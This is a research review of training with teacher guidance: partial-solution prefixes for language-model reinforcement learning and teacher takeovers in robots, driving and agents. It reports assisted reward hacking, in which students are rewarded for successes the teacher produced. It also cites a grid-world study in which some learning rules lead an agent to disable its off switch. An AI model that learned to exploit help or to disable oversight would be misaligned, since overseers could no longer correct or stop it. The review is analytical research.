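A student given a hint still has to write the whole solution. If the teacher writes part of it, the student can succeed even more easily, but training may then reward attempts in which the student didn't write the hardest steps. Results are mixed on whether the student learns to write those steps alone. In several experiments it learned to some extent, even though the training update excluded the teacher's words. In another it learned almost nothing until the update included them.

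### POPE's short prefixes

Qu and colleagues collected mathematics problems that the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in 128 attempts. For each problem, they cut a human solution at evenly spaced points and, before training, had the model continue from each cut. They used the shortest prefix that led to a correct answer as the guidance for that problem throughout training. If no prefix worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. They wanted short prefixes because a long one solves most of the problem and leaves the student little to learn that it could use without help.

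The prefix goes into the prompt, with an instruction to study it and complete the solution. Half of the hard training prompts contain this guidance, and the other half are the same problems without it. Each version has its own group of eight attempts, so GRPO compares guided attempts only with other guided attempts. The student can therefore still learn from the guided ones when every unguided attempt fails.

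The table gives accuracy without guidance, in per cent. HMMT is a mathematics tournament that is usually harder than AIME.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, any of 16 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7.42 | 48.13 | 29.06 |
| Hard problems without guidance | 13.55 | 32.89 | 49.58 | 31.04 |
| Hard problems with and without guidance (POPE) | 15.50 | 42.53 | 53.12 | 37.81 |
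| Imitation of whole solutions | 2.00 | 12.37 | 33.89 | 24.50 |
| Imitation of the prefix and a correct continuation | 5.14 | 24.50 | 38.12 | 30.08 |

The student had trained on these hard problems, so only the last two columns measure success on new ones. Most of the single-attempt gain on the hard problems came from ordinary training, and guidance added two points. Guidance had a larger effect on the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, raising it by almost ten points. The 3.5-point gain on AIME amounts to about one problem in thirty.

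Guidance helped most when training also included easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems added, single-attempt accuracy on the hard set was 2.2% without guidance and 14.0% with it. Qu and colleagues attribute the low accuracy without guidance to ray interference, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems that already earn reward while progress on others stalls.

To isolate this effect, they trained the student on one hard problem paired with one easier problem. Progress on the hard problem was slower when the easier one was unrelated, and faster when it was a guided version of the hard problem. Before training, the student had similar success rates on both easier problems, so the benefit of guidance came from practising something close to the target, not just from earning reward more often. This result supports their account of transfer, as does a test in which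 they forbade the student to restate the guidance.

In a more unusual test of transfer, Setlur and colleagues trained a student on one hard problem while its prompt also contained a different problem and its full solution. When the two problems shared a strategy, the student solved the problem it was practising within four attempts 63% of the time, and the one it had only read 60% of the time. After ordinary training on the first problem alone, it solved that problem 18% of the time and improved little on the other. When the problems were unrelated, the extra text did not help. The experiment used only three problems, but it shows that a student can learn from text in its context that it is never trained to reproduce, provided the text helps with what it has to write.

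### QuestA and the length of the partial solution

*QuestA* made the cleanest comparison of training with and without partial solutions. The student was Nemotron-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The hints came from the final write-ups of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, without the long exploration that preceded them. The prompt included half of the write-up for the first 100 training steps and a quarter for the next 1,900. The table shows accuracy without hints, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

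| Partial solution during training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained student | 53.14 |
| None | 60.44 |
| Half throughout | 60.26 |
| Half, then a quarter | 63.26 |

All three trained students had 2,000 steps of training. The shortened hints added 2.82 points on average and between 2.3 and 3.4 on each benchmark. They also saved time, since after 1,100 steps the student trained with them was already slightly ahead of the student trained without them.

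Giving the student half a solution throughout training worked no better than giving no hint, so QuestA's whole gain depended on shortening the hint. A quarter of a solution helps only a little. Before training, the student failed all eight attempts on 3,812 of roughly 26,000 problems without a hint, on 3,155 with a quarter of the solution and on only 143 with half. The QuestA student therefore spent 95% of its training on problems almost as hard as the originals. A final stage without hints brought no further gain, perhaps because removing the quarter-solution made the problems only slightly harder.

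*QuestA* does not report repeated runs. Its students never faced the original problems during the main training, so its success doesn't depend on the even mix that POPE uses. Both methods, however, give the student little help for most of training.

The experiments differ in whether they change the amount of help as the student improves. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* starts with no help and reveals another part of the solution after each round of failures. It keeps a guided answer for training only if that answer earns more than every unguided attempt. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026), a study of models that recommend products, chooses the shortest useful prefix once and keeps it. Fixing the length this way did better on most measures than recomputing it during training, which supports POPE's simpler rule.

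### Repeating POPE with smaller students

In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) reran POPE and PrefixRL (Setlur and colleagues' method) on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. For the largest model, they collected 595 training problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy, in per cent, on three sets of new problems attempted without guidance.

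| Student's parameters | GRPO | PrefixRL | POPE | Off-Context GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 27.8 | 28.4 | 30.3 | 31.7 |
| 3 billion | 23.5 | 23.4 | 24.0 | 25.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 17.6 | 16.4 | 17.9 | 19.4 |

POPE beats GRPO by 2.5 points with the largest student, but by only 0.5 and 0.3 points with the two smaller ones. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that small students transfer less of what they learn on guided problems to unguided ones. The largest student's scores are averages over three training runs, but the smaller students' scores come from one run each, so the smaller leads could be chance.

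The three-billion-parameter student solved 6.1% of the training problems without guidance after POPE, compared with 1.0% after GRPO. The student trained with POPE had therefore learned to solve more of these problems alone, but it had not improved on new ones. This is a failure to generalise, which is different from assisted reward hacking.

Off-Context GRPO, in the last column, weights guided attempts with the same kind of ratio as Beacon. Agrawal and colleagues work out what the exact weight does on average, before any clipping. If the student succeeds with probability $p$ alone and $q$ with guidance, the average weights are

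$$\frac{p}{q}\ \text{ for successes},\qquad \frac{1-p}{1-q}\ \text{ for failures}$$

With $p=0.01$ and $q=0.5$, these are 0.02 and 1.98. The correction removes nearly all the credit for assisted successes, so most of the learning comes from failures. The three-billion-parameter student's results are consistent with this. After the correction, it solved 1.3% of the training problems, far fewer than after POPE, but it did better on new ones. Its gain may come more from discouraging bad answers in general than from learning what the guidance contained.

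### Training on the teacher's words

*PIVOT* presents the strongest evidence against using the teacher's text only as context. Some of its experiments use Survo, a puzzle where the player fills a grid with given numbers so that the rows and columns add up correctly. The student was Qwen3-1.7B, and the teacher was Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a larger model that reasons at length before answering.

In an experiment modelled on POPE, two of every eight training attempts began with up to 4,096 tokens written by the teacher, and the update excluded those tokens. After training, 0.03% of the student's unassisted attempts succeeded, compared with 0.05% before. The test has 500 puzzles with eight attempts each, so these rates correspond to about one and two successes. When the prefixes came only from teacher attempts that had ended correctly, unassisted accuracy rose to 0.14%, or five or six successes. When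 training also moved the student's token probabilities on the prefix towards the teacher's, unassisted accuracy reached 59.05%, and the student solved 94% of the puzzles at least once in eight attempts.

The comparison shows how much the student can learn from the teacher's words when training includes them. It does not establish that the student in the prefix-only runs was hacking its reward. *PIVOT* does not report how often that student succeeded with a prefix, and the overall training reward improved little. If the student mostly failed even with a prefix, it had few assisted successes to exploit.

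#### A correction in the middle of an attempt

In the full method, the student writes the first 512 tokens, the teacher continues from there, and then the student takes over again. The teacher writes up to 4,096 tokens on logic games and 8,192 on mathematics. Two of the eight attempts contain such a correction and six are the student's own. GRPO compares all eight, and a further term applies to the teacher's tokens only:

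$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \beta_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ref}} + \beta_T\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The middle term keeps the student close to a fixed reference model. The last term, token-level supervision, compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for each next token. Its weight $\beta_T$ falls from 0.1 to 0 during training, so the emphasis shifts from imitation to reward.

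The divergence between teacher and student can be measured in either direction. Forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\|\pi_\theta)$, penalises the student for giving too little probability to continuations that the teacher might produce, while reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T)$, penalises it for producing continuations that are unlikely under the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives two continuations equal probability, while the student gives one 99% and the other 1%. The forward divergence is 1.61 and the reverse is 0.64. Reverse supervision therefore penalises a student less for settling on one of the teacher's methods and ignoring the other.

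*PIVOT* compares its method with two others that each use part of its approach. LUFFY replaces one of the eight attempts with a complete teacher solution and trains on it with adjusted weights. KDRL has the student write every attempt and adds token-level supervision throughout. This supervision can be confusing after an early mistake. In one KDRL attempt, the teacher's probabilities repeatedly split between "Wait", which would start a correction, and words such as "So", which would continue the faulty reasoning. Whichever word the teacher preferred, the attempt continued with the student's wrong solution. In PIVOT, the teacher writes out the correction, so the student also trains on what comes after "Wait".

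The table gives unassisted accuracy in per cent. The student had 1.7 billion parameters for the games and 4 billion for mathematics. "Hard mathematics" is a set of 2,000 new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

| Training | Survo | Minesweeper | Kakurasu | Hard mathematics | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 5.04 | 49.17 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.05 | 1.94 | 0.00 | 20.70 | 49.74 |
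| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 39.77 | 13.44 | 1.38 | 8.82 | 49.21 |
| LUFFY | 1.30 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 16.66 | 46.93 |
| Prefixes as context (POPE-style) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 22.09 | 46.61 |
| KDRL | 41.68 | 13.88 | 2.93 | 17.11 | 43.39 |
| PIVOT, forward | 50.70 | 19.25 | 3.52 | 22.48 | 52.45 |
| PIVOT, reverse | 72.90 | 25.44 | 8.38 | 23.05 | 52.08 |

PIVOT with reverse supervision averaged 35.6% over the three games, compared with 19.5% for KDRL, the best of the other methods. On hard mathematics, it scored only one point higher than POPE-style training, which scored 1.4 points higher than reinforcement learning alone. *PIVOT* reports no repeated training runs, so the three methods' order on mathematics is uncertain.

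PIVOT's lead over KDRL has more than one possible cause. PIVOT lets the teacher write part of the attempt, and it also fades its supervision to zero, whereas KDRL keeps supervision at full strength to the end. The second difference could partly explain why KDRL lost almost 12 points on AIME 2024 relative to the untrained student while PIVOT gained.

#### When the teacher steps in

With forward supervision, a short opening by the student gave better results than a teacher's prefix on all three games.

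| Length of student's opening | Survo | Minesweeper | Kakurasu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.90 | 14.81 | 0.57 |
| 512 tokens | 50.70 | 19.25 | 3.52 |
| 1,024 tokens | 49.88 | 17.94 | 3.77 |
| 2,048 tokens | 51.55 | 12.50 | 3.32 |

Each attempt on the games ends at 8,192 tokens, so longer openings leave fewer tokens to finish. On Minesweeper, waiting 2,048 tokens before bringing in the teacher did worse than letting the teacher start.

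The first Survo figure differs from the 59.05% in the earlier prefix comparison even though both experiments supervised a prefix with forward divergence, and *PIVOT* does not explain why. If the higher score came from verified prefixes, checking that the teacher's attempts ended correctly helped more on Survo than choosing a better moment to intervene.

The experimenters used Minesweeper to test whether the opening helps because it moves supervision to later, more informative tokens. They replaced the student's 512-token opening with one written by the teacher and changed nothing else. If that explanation were right, the teacher's opening should have worked at least as well, but accuracy fell substantially. This is probably because the student begins every unassisted attempt with its own kind of opening, and supervision on how to continue from a better opening is less useful if the student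 rarely writes one.

A case study compared the arrangements on one Survo puzzle with ten empty cells. When the teacher wrote first, it filled two cells in its segment. A partly trained student then failed in all four continuations, though the teacher completed all four from the same point. When the student wrote the first 512 tokens, the teacher filled all ten cells before handing back, and the student succeeded every time. When the student wrote the first 2,048 tokens, it could fill the cells that remained after the teacher's segment but ran out of tokens before giving the answer.

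The successful case shows why assisted reward is a poor measure of the student's ability. The student only had to check a completed grid and write it out. GRPO would reward that continuation like any other correct one, so if the student learned how to solve the puzzle from this attempt, it must have learned from the teacher's segment.

#### Teacher strength and the amount of supervision

Replacing the teacher with a 30-billion-parameter model raised the students' accuracy from 50.70% to 53.75% on Survo, from 19.25% to 40.12% on Minesweeper and from 3.52% to 17.27% on Kakurasu. These runs also used forward supervision. The students evidently learned more from the stronger teacher, but *PIVOT* does not report either teacher's own accuracy, so it is unclear how close the students came to matching their teachers.

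Another experiment divided a fixed total of 8,000 teacher tokens among two, four or eight attempts. Survo accuracy was 50.70% with two attempts, 43.50% with four and 33.50% with eight. *PIVOT* attributes the decline to shorter corrections, which may end before the teacher finishes a line of reasoning. But a group contains eight attempts, so correcting all eight also leaves the student with no unassisted practice, and the experiment does not separate these two possible causes.

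Accuracy also depended on how detailed the supervision was. Training compares the student with the teacher only on the teacher's most probable next tokens and groups the rest together. Keeping 30 tokens instead of 10 raised Survo accuracy from 35.23% to 50.70%, but keeping 50 brought no consistent improvement.

### Why the results differ

The two studies' results differ mostly on the logic games. On hard mathematics, POPE-style training beat reinforcement learning alone by 1.4 points in *PIVOT* and by two points in the original study, both with four-billion-parameter students. The results also conflict on AIME 2025, where POPE-style training scored three points lower in one study and 3.5 points higher in the other, but each difference equals about one problem.

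One explanation for the results on the games is that the student almost never succeeded alone. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, the student started with a 0.57% success rate on the hard set. At that rate, eight unguided attempts at each of 256 problems would yield about a dozen successes per pass, and training made many passes. On Survo, the untrained student succeeded 0.05% of the time, so six unguided attempts at each of 2,000 puzzles would yield about 18 successes over all three passes of training. Even if the prefixes made the student better at finishing puzzles, it had few chances to connect that skill to an opening it wrote itself.

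Low initial ability can't be the whole explanation. Setlur and colleagues used problems that an eight-billion-parameter Llama student had failed in all 512 attempts. A model wrote the prefixes, which covered 40% to 80% of a solution, and the update excluded them. With the same total compute, unassisted accuracy on those problems still ended 45 points above that of the strongest alternative, which imitated the solutions before reinforcement learning. Prefixes from a different family of models worked about as well. So neither the length of a prefix nor its origin in another model is enough to prevent transfer.

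The choice of prefix may matter more. POPE looks for a point from which the untrained student can succeed, whereas *PIVOT* gives its POPE-style student a fixed number of teacher tokens. In the case study, this prefix left eight of ten cells empty, and the student couldn't finish. Verifying the teacher's final answer does not fix this, because a prefix that the teacher can complete correctly can still be useless to a weaker student.

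*PIVOT* also puts guided and unguided attempts in the same group, whereas POPE and PrefixRL keep them separate. If both guided attempts succeed and all six unguided ones fail, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The update then discourages everything the student tried alone, including sensible openings, without showing it a better opening. In the original POPE, six or eight failures on the unguided problem would have had no effect. This could explain why the prefixes seem to have hurt performance on Minesweeper, where reinforcement learning alone reached 1.94% and POPE-style training reached 0.00%.

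POPE also tells the student to study the partial solution and build on it, and changing that instruction alone reduced transfer. The POPE-style runs in *PIVOT* instead begin the student's answer with the teacher's text. The student used on the games was also small, and Agrawal and colleagues found little transfer to new problems at similar sizes. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The most useful experiment would run POPE on Survo as Qu and colleagues designed it, with prefixes chosen for the student and separate groups.

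### Correction or imitation

Supervising the teacher's words addresses the gap that theory predicts. In the two-step example, reward for hinted successes exerts no pull on the student's 1% chance of choosing the right strategy, and unassisted reward exerts a pull of only 0.005. If the teacher chooses that strategy 99% of the time, forward supervision pulls with a strength of 0.98 and reverse supervision with a strength of 0.09, before multiplying by $\beta_T$. The supervision works on every attempt with a correction, even if the final answer is wrong. (The example doesn't explain why reverse supervision did better on the games, since its first push is weaker.)

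The training worked well in practice on Survo, where a student that could solve almost nothing now solves 73% of new puzzles alone. But much of that skill probably came from imitation. A student trained on 5,000 verified teacher solutions before ordinary reinforcement learning reached 40%, and one trained with KDRL reached 42%. *PIVOT* doesn't show how much reinforcement contributed to the rest, because it includes no run that keeps the corrections and the supervision but drops the reward. Imitation alone doesn't guarantee success, since a student trained with LUFFY on complete teacher solutions reached 1.3%.

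Where reinforcement learning already works, imitation has been less useful and sometimes harmful. On hard mathematics, imitation followed by reinforcement learning scored 12 points below reinforcement learning alone. Qu and colleagues found an even larger relative loss when they trained on human solutions, and could not get LUFFY to train stably on them. They suggest that such solutions differ too much from the student's reasoning. Setlur and colleagues found that imitation made the student's word choice much less varied, which leaves later training with fewer alternatives to explore.

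When the update excludes the teacher's words, the student can also learn to reject them, as it did with the Erdős–Gallai theorem in the experiments of Setlur and colleagues. Supervision would have pushed the student back towards using the theorem. PIVOT limits this effect by gradually reducing the supervision, but it still needs a teacher model that can supply token probabilities and correct the student's own reasoning. Stored human solutions provide neither token probabilities nor corrections, and giving the student a short prefix of such a solution to build on has so far worked better than imitation.

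## Training in which the teacher takes over actions

When a teacher takes over a car or a robot, it changes the situation the student has to continue from, whereas a student can still reconsider text that a teacher has written as part of a solution, as in PIVOT. The final reward after a takeover depends on what both of them did. How the training program values the moments before the takeover largely determines whether the student learns from the episode or comes to rely on the teacher.

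### How rescues inflate value estimates

Suppose a robot arm holds a part at a bad angle. From there it completes the task alone 10% of the time, and a human operator rescues 80% of the attempts that would otherwise fail. The chance of success is then

$$0.1 + 0.9\times 0.8 = 0.82$$

A value function fitted to training outcomes will settle near 0.82. That forecast is accurate while the operator is present but about eight times too high for the arm alone.

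How much harm this does depends on whether the operator rescues some mistakes more reliably than others. Suppose the arm succeeds alone 30% of the time from a better angle. If the operator rescues 80% of failures from either angle, the values are 0.82 for the bad angle and 0.86 for the better one. The better angle still ranks higher, but its lead has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 4, so the arm is slower to learn to prefer it. Now suppose the operator spots the bad angle early and rescues 95% of failures there, but rescues only 70% from the better angle, where failures are unexpected. The values become 0.955 and 0.79, and training favours the bad angle.

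*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing robot methods learn in the same way from every step of a successful attempt, even if a human had to intervene.

### Learning rules that ignore takeovers

In theory, some learning rules should be immune to this. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied what algorithms learn when the executed action can differ from the one the policy chose. In one case, a supervisor overrides an agent during training but not afterwards. They write that the policy should not learn to rely on such interventions.

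Many algorithms learn a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. They move it towards the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, which they compute in different ways. The table compares three of these rules with evolution strategies, which adjust the whole policy according to its total reward. The last column comes from a small grid world in which a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch.

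| Learning rule | Basis for the next state's value | Allows for future takeovers | Disabled the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best available action | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | The action the policy would choose | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action actually executed | Yes | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | None (total reward only) | Yes | Yes |

Suppose an arm has jammed a part. Pushing harder never works, and backing off works 90% of the time. The arm backs off by itself in 10% of cases, and the operator takes over and does it in the rest. Empirical Sarsa values the jam at 0.9, because either the arm or the operator always backs off. Virtual Sarsa values it at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is the arm's actual chance of success without the operator. Q-learning also values it at 0.9, because it assumes that the arm will choose the best action from then on. The arm won't do so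 until it has learned to back off, so a rule that ignores takeovers can still overstate what the student can currently do.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values that would be optimal if nobody ever intervened. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if its policy gradually settles on the actions with the highest values. Both results require every action to be executed repeatedly in every state. A reliable operator breaks this condition. If the operator always prevents the arm from pushing, the data contain no evidence that pushing fails. Adding randomness to the policy may not fix this, because only executed actions count.

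What the program learns also depends on which action it records. If it records the push it chose for the arm, followed by the operator's success, it credits the push. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning adapts to interventions if the program records actions as they were before the intervention changed them.

Their experiments used interventions that reduced the agent's reward, and the algorithms that accounted for these interventions learned to avoid them. A rescue increases reward, so the same algorithms should learn to prefer situations that lead to one. Their experiments did not test this inference from the theory. It probably extends to GRPO, which also learns from the total reward of an attempt.

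### Why robots can still overvalue mistakes

HIL-SERL, the robot system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, computes the next state's value from actions sampled from the arm's own policy, as virtual Sarsa does. With unlimited data, rescues should therefore not inflate its value estimates. But its developers warn against long rescues, which suggests that rescues do inflate them.

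The likely reason is a lack of data on the arm's own attempts. After a jam, most of the recorded movements are the operator's, and they ended in success. A neural network that estimates the value of the arm's next movement will tend to extrapolate from these successes, so its estimate stays too high until the arm has tried and failed. This would explain why the warning concerns long rescues and the early stages of training in particular. HIL-SERL also stores the operator's actions in two data sets and the arm's in only one. Each training batch draws half its data from each set, so the operator's actions carry extra weight.

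The warning is practical advice, as is the recommended alternative, in which operators make specific corrections, let the arm explore otherwise, and intervene less as it improves. With this approach, the arms in the 2024 study reached 100% success on every task after one to six hours of training. Policies that only imitated a similar amount of human data averaged 49.7%, and reached 29% on inserting a memory card. So takeovers during training need not leave a robot dependent on its operator. However, live corrections were impractical for one task in the study, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, and the arm learned it from demonstrations instead.

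Later methods try to correct the value estimates directly. *ReF-HIL* describes one, PACT, that uses successful demonstrations to find the poor parts of an attempt and lowers their estimated value. This can leave the human's good actions undervalued, so ReF-HIL corrects their values with a separate estimate learned from successful human experience. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of takeovers to shape the reward. It keeps a policy learned by imitation fixed and uses the human's actions as examples to train a second policy that adjusts the first one's movements.

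### Charges and limits in driving

Peng and colleagues limited how often takeovers could happen, to keep the student from provoking them. Li, Peng and Zhou went further in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) and gave the student no reward for driving, so it gains nothing from a takeover that helps it complete a trip. Their method, HACO, penalizes the student when a human takes over, and the penalty is larger the more the student's action differs in direction from the human's.

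If the reward for success stays in place, a charge has to be large to cancel the effect of rescues. In the example of the bad angle, a charge of $k$ per takeover changes the value to

$$0.1 + 0.9\,(0.8-k)$$

At $k=0.2$ this is 0.64, still far above the arm's own 0.10. The inflation disappears only when the charge equals the teacher's success rate, here $k=0.8$, so a better teacher requires a higher charge.

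Another early concern was that if an imperfect teacher takes over whenever it would have acted differently, it also overrides a student that has found something better. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with a method called TS2C (teacher-student shared control), in which the teacher takes over only if it estimates that the student's action will lead to a clearly worse outcome. The student can then act differently from the teacher and eventually surpass it.

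#### A teacher that withdraws as driving becomes safer

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, trained a simulated car to change lanes on a motorway. Their teacher is far from an expert. It learned to drive in a simpler environment, where it earned reward only for moving. In the student's environment it takes over when the student comes too close to another car, and it keeps control until the end of the episode. The measure of danger is

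$$c=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{d}{1.2\,v}\Big)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the other car in metres and $v$ is the student's speed in metres per second. At 20 metres per second, any distance of 24 metres or more costs nothing, and a distance of 12 metres costs 0.5.

The teacher steps in when $c$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which changes after each period $e$ of training:

$$\tau(e+1)=\tau(e)+\kappa\,\big(r^*-\hat r(e)\big)$$

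Here $\hat r$ is the share of recent steps in which the teacher was in control, $r^*$ is a reference rate, and $\kappa$ is 0.5. The program also keeps the threshold $\tau$ within fixed limits. With $r^*=0.05$, the threshold rises by 0.02 if the teacher was in control 1% of the time, and falls by 0.10 if it was in control 25% of the time. Unlike a quota, this rule makes the teacher step in sooner when the student needs many rescues, and lets the teacher withdraw only as the student becomes safer.

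The rate of takeovers fell during training and stayed lower than with Peng and colleagues' method. This alone is weak evidence that the student improved, because a higher threshold reduces takeovers even if the driving stays the same. Huang, Li and colleagues therefore also tested the policies separately. The table gives results in medium traffic.

| Policy | Reward | Safety cost | Crashes | Speed (m/s) |
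|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 30.37 | 0.25 | 1% | 18.8 |
| Untrained student | 16.29 | 1.96 | 75% | 20.3 |
| Student, full method | 47.34 | 0.11 | 1% | 21.8 |
| Student, full method but a fixed takeover rule | 46.99 | 0.28 | 6% | 19.3 |
| Student, fixed takeovers and nothing else | 37.30 | 0.75 | 39% | 20.1 |
| Student, method of Peng and colleagues | 44.55 | 0.60 | 3% | 20.7 |
| Student, no teacher (SAC-Lag) | 43.57 | 1.69 | 8% | 20.8 |

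The full method produced a student that earned much more reward than its teacher and crashed no more often. Adjusting the threshold barely affected reward. Its main benefit was fewer crashes, since the student crashed six times as often with a fixed rule.

The student trained with fixed takeovers alone is the most worrying case. It crashed in 39% of episodes, compared with 1% for its teacher and 8% for a student that never had a teacher. The student may never have learned to handle dangerous moments because the teacher always handled them. Poor use of the teacher's data could also explain the crashes, since adding a weight that discounts teacher actions the student would be unlikely to choose cut them to 21%. Telling the two explanations apart would require testing each student both with and without the teacher.

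The full method also penalizes actions to which the teacher gives a low probability, and the penalty grows when the student drives unsafely. In traffic recorded on a real motorway, this method's student crashed in 9% of episodes, compared with 11% for the method of Peng and colleagues. So even the best student was much less safe in this traffic than in the kind it had trained in.

Huang, Li and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the reward earned by student and teacher together can differ from what the teacher would earn alone. The bound tightens as the teacher takes over in more of the situations where the two disagree. It doesn't limit how badly the student performs alone, since a teacher that always takes over makes the difference zero however bad the student is. The bound is also very loose. At their discount factor of 0.99, it excludes no possible difference in reward unless takeovers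 cover more than 99% of the disagreement, even under the most favourable assumptions about the student.

### What happens to reward as control returns

In a study of simulated network defence, the student's reward fell visibly as the teacher gave up control. The study, *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2025), compared four ways of using a teacher, with ten training runs for each. One was action masking, which at full strength gives every action except the teacher's recommendation a probability of zero, so the teacher decides what the student does.

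Under masking, the student earned a reward of about 50 from the start. As the mask faded, its reward dropped to about 40 before recovering, so some of the early reward had come from the teacher's choices. In another version, the student could choose any action involving the computer the teacher had picked. It earned less under guidance, but its reward dropped less afterwards.

Training the student to predict the teacher's choice worked best. The student reached the teacher's level after about 20 episodes, compared with 110 without a teacher, though ordinary training had caught up by about episode 180. Simply adding the teacher's recommendation to the student's input made no clear difference. The researchers analyzed the student's decisions and found no sign that it had learned to turn the recommendation into an action, so besides becoming dependent on help, a student can also fail to use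 it.

### Random takeovers for language-model agents

Language-model agents work in turns, for example by giving a command in a simulated kitchen and reading the result. On-policy distillation trains them on text they wrote themselves, with token-level supervision from a teacher. If an agent goes wrong early, it soon reaches situations the teacher would rarely have reached, where that supervision may be unreliable. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) proposed letting the teacher take over some of the turns to keep the agent on course.

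The student first proposes a whole turn, including its reasoning and its command. For each token, the program computes the ratio $\rho$ of the teacher's probability to the student's, and from it the score $\rho-1-\log \rho$. The average over the turn is $s$, and the teacher takes over with probability

$$\alpha=\frac{s}{1+s}$$

The teacher takes over one time in five when $s$ is 0.25 and half the time when $s$ is 1. When it takes over, it discards the student's proposal and writes the turn itself. The student continues from the result.

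On average, the token score equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher, but a single token can distort it. In a 20-token turn where the two models agree on 19 tokens, the chance of a takeover is 7% if the remaining token is a tenth as likely under the teacher as under the student, and 25% if it is ten times as likely. The teacher is therefore more likely to take over when the student has chosen a token that the teacher favors but the student rarely picks. The average is still correct because the student seldom makes such choices.

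The student learns from the teacher's turns using the same kind of ratio as Beacon, so tokens it would almost never have written count for little. It is trained only to match the teacher's probabilities. Task success does not affect the update, so the student cannot be rewarded for succeeding with the teacher's help.

Leaving the discarded proposals out of the gradient would matter if success did earn reward. The student's proposal affects whether the teacher takes over, so an exact gradient of total reward would include it. If takeovers led to success, that gradient would make the proposals that trigger them more likely. Leaving the proposals out removes this incentive on the turn of the takeover, but reward could still reinforce the student's actions on earlier turns.

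#### What the controlled comparisons show

The students had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters and the teacher had 4 billion. The student worked alone in all tests, and the figures are averages over several runs. The table shows the larger student's success rates, in per cent, on three kinds of household task from ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments.

| Training | Place two objects | Heat and place | Look | ScienceWorld |
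|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 7.7 | 36.1 | 6.3 |
| Distillation without takeovers | 38.7 | 21.7 | 22.2 | 17.1 |
| FutureBridge-OPD | 64.7 | 57.5 | 66.5 | 22.2 |
| Random takeovers | 69.1 | 62.0 | 73.7 | 27.5 |
| Teacher itself | 66.2 | 57.6 | 83.3 | 26.1 |

Takeovers raised unassisted success on these tasks by 10 to 52 points compared with distillation alone. On "Look", distillation without takeovers left the student worse than before training, while training with takeovers doubled its original score. This is good evidence that a student can learn from takeovers without coming to need them.

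FutureBridge-OPD, the strongest competing method that uses takeovers, checks whether a short intervention by the teacher helps the student afterwards. When Liu, Luo and colleagues gave each method the same number of takeovers, their own method still led by 1.4 to 7.0 points. Choosing takeovers at random also beat using a fixed threshold. On ScienceWorld, the random rule reached 27.5%, compared with 23.2% for the best of three thresholds. This may be partly because the random rule sometimes leaves the student to deal with the consequences of a doubtful action.

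The training curves show the teacher writing less of the text as the student and teacher come to agree. The takeover rule stays fixed during training, so this decline is more informative than in the driving study. But the decline measures agreement with the teacher, and the student can agree with the teacher even when the teacher fails. On ScienceWorld, the teacher solves only about a quarter of the tasks.

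#### What the paired records show

Liu, Luo and colleagues also show pairs of training runs on the same task, one early and one late. In one pair, the agent has to find two pens and put both in a desk. The teacher took nine of the 24 turns in the early run, and four commands had no effect. The later run took 21 turns, with no takeovers and no wasted commands. Both runs earned the same reward of 1, even though in the early run the teacher started the search, fetched the second pen and found the way back to the desk.

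In another pair of runs, the task was to cool a bowl and put it on the dining table. Takeovers fell from seven in 19 turns to none in eight. In a third pair, the student first tried five times to use a microwave it was not standing at, until the teacher walked to the microwave and opened it. In the later run, the student did this by itself, although the teacher had already made two other moves.

It is tempting to take the runs without takeovers as a sign that the teacher was no longer needed. The printed scores suggest that chance played a large part. In the later run with the pens, $s$ ranged from 0.161 to 0.516. Even if all 21 turns had the lowest of these scores, the chance of no takeover would be

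$$\Big(\frac{1}{1+0.161}\Big)^{21}\approx 0.04$$

At a more typical score of 0.35, it would be about 0.2%, and the expected number of takeovers would be five or six. For the bowl, the same calculation gives 6% to 12%. By the program's measure, the two models still disagreed enough for the teacher to take over regularly.

The records show that the student completed these tasks without help at least once, but not how often it could do so. They also come from tasks on which the student was training. The researchers chose three pairs from thousands of tasks to illustrate how skills move from teacher to student. The evidence that the student became independent in general comes from the separate tests.

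### Ending guidance when the student catches up

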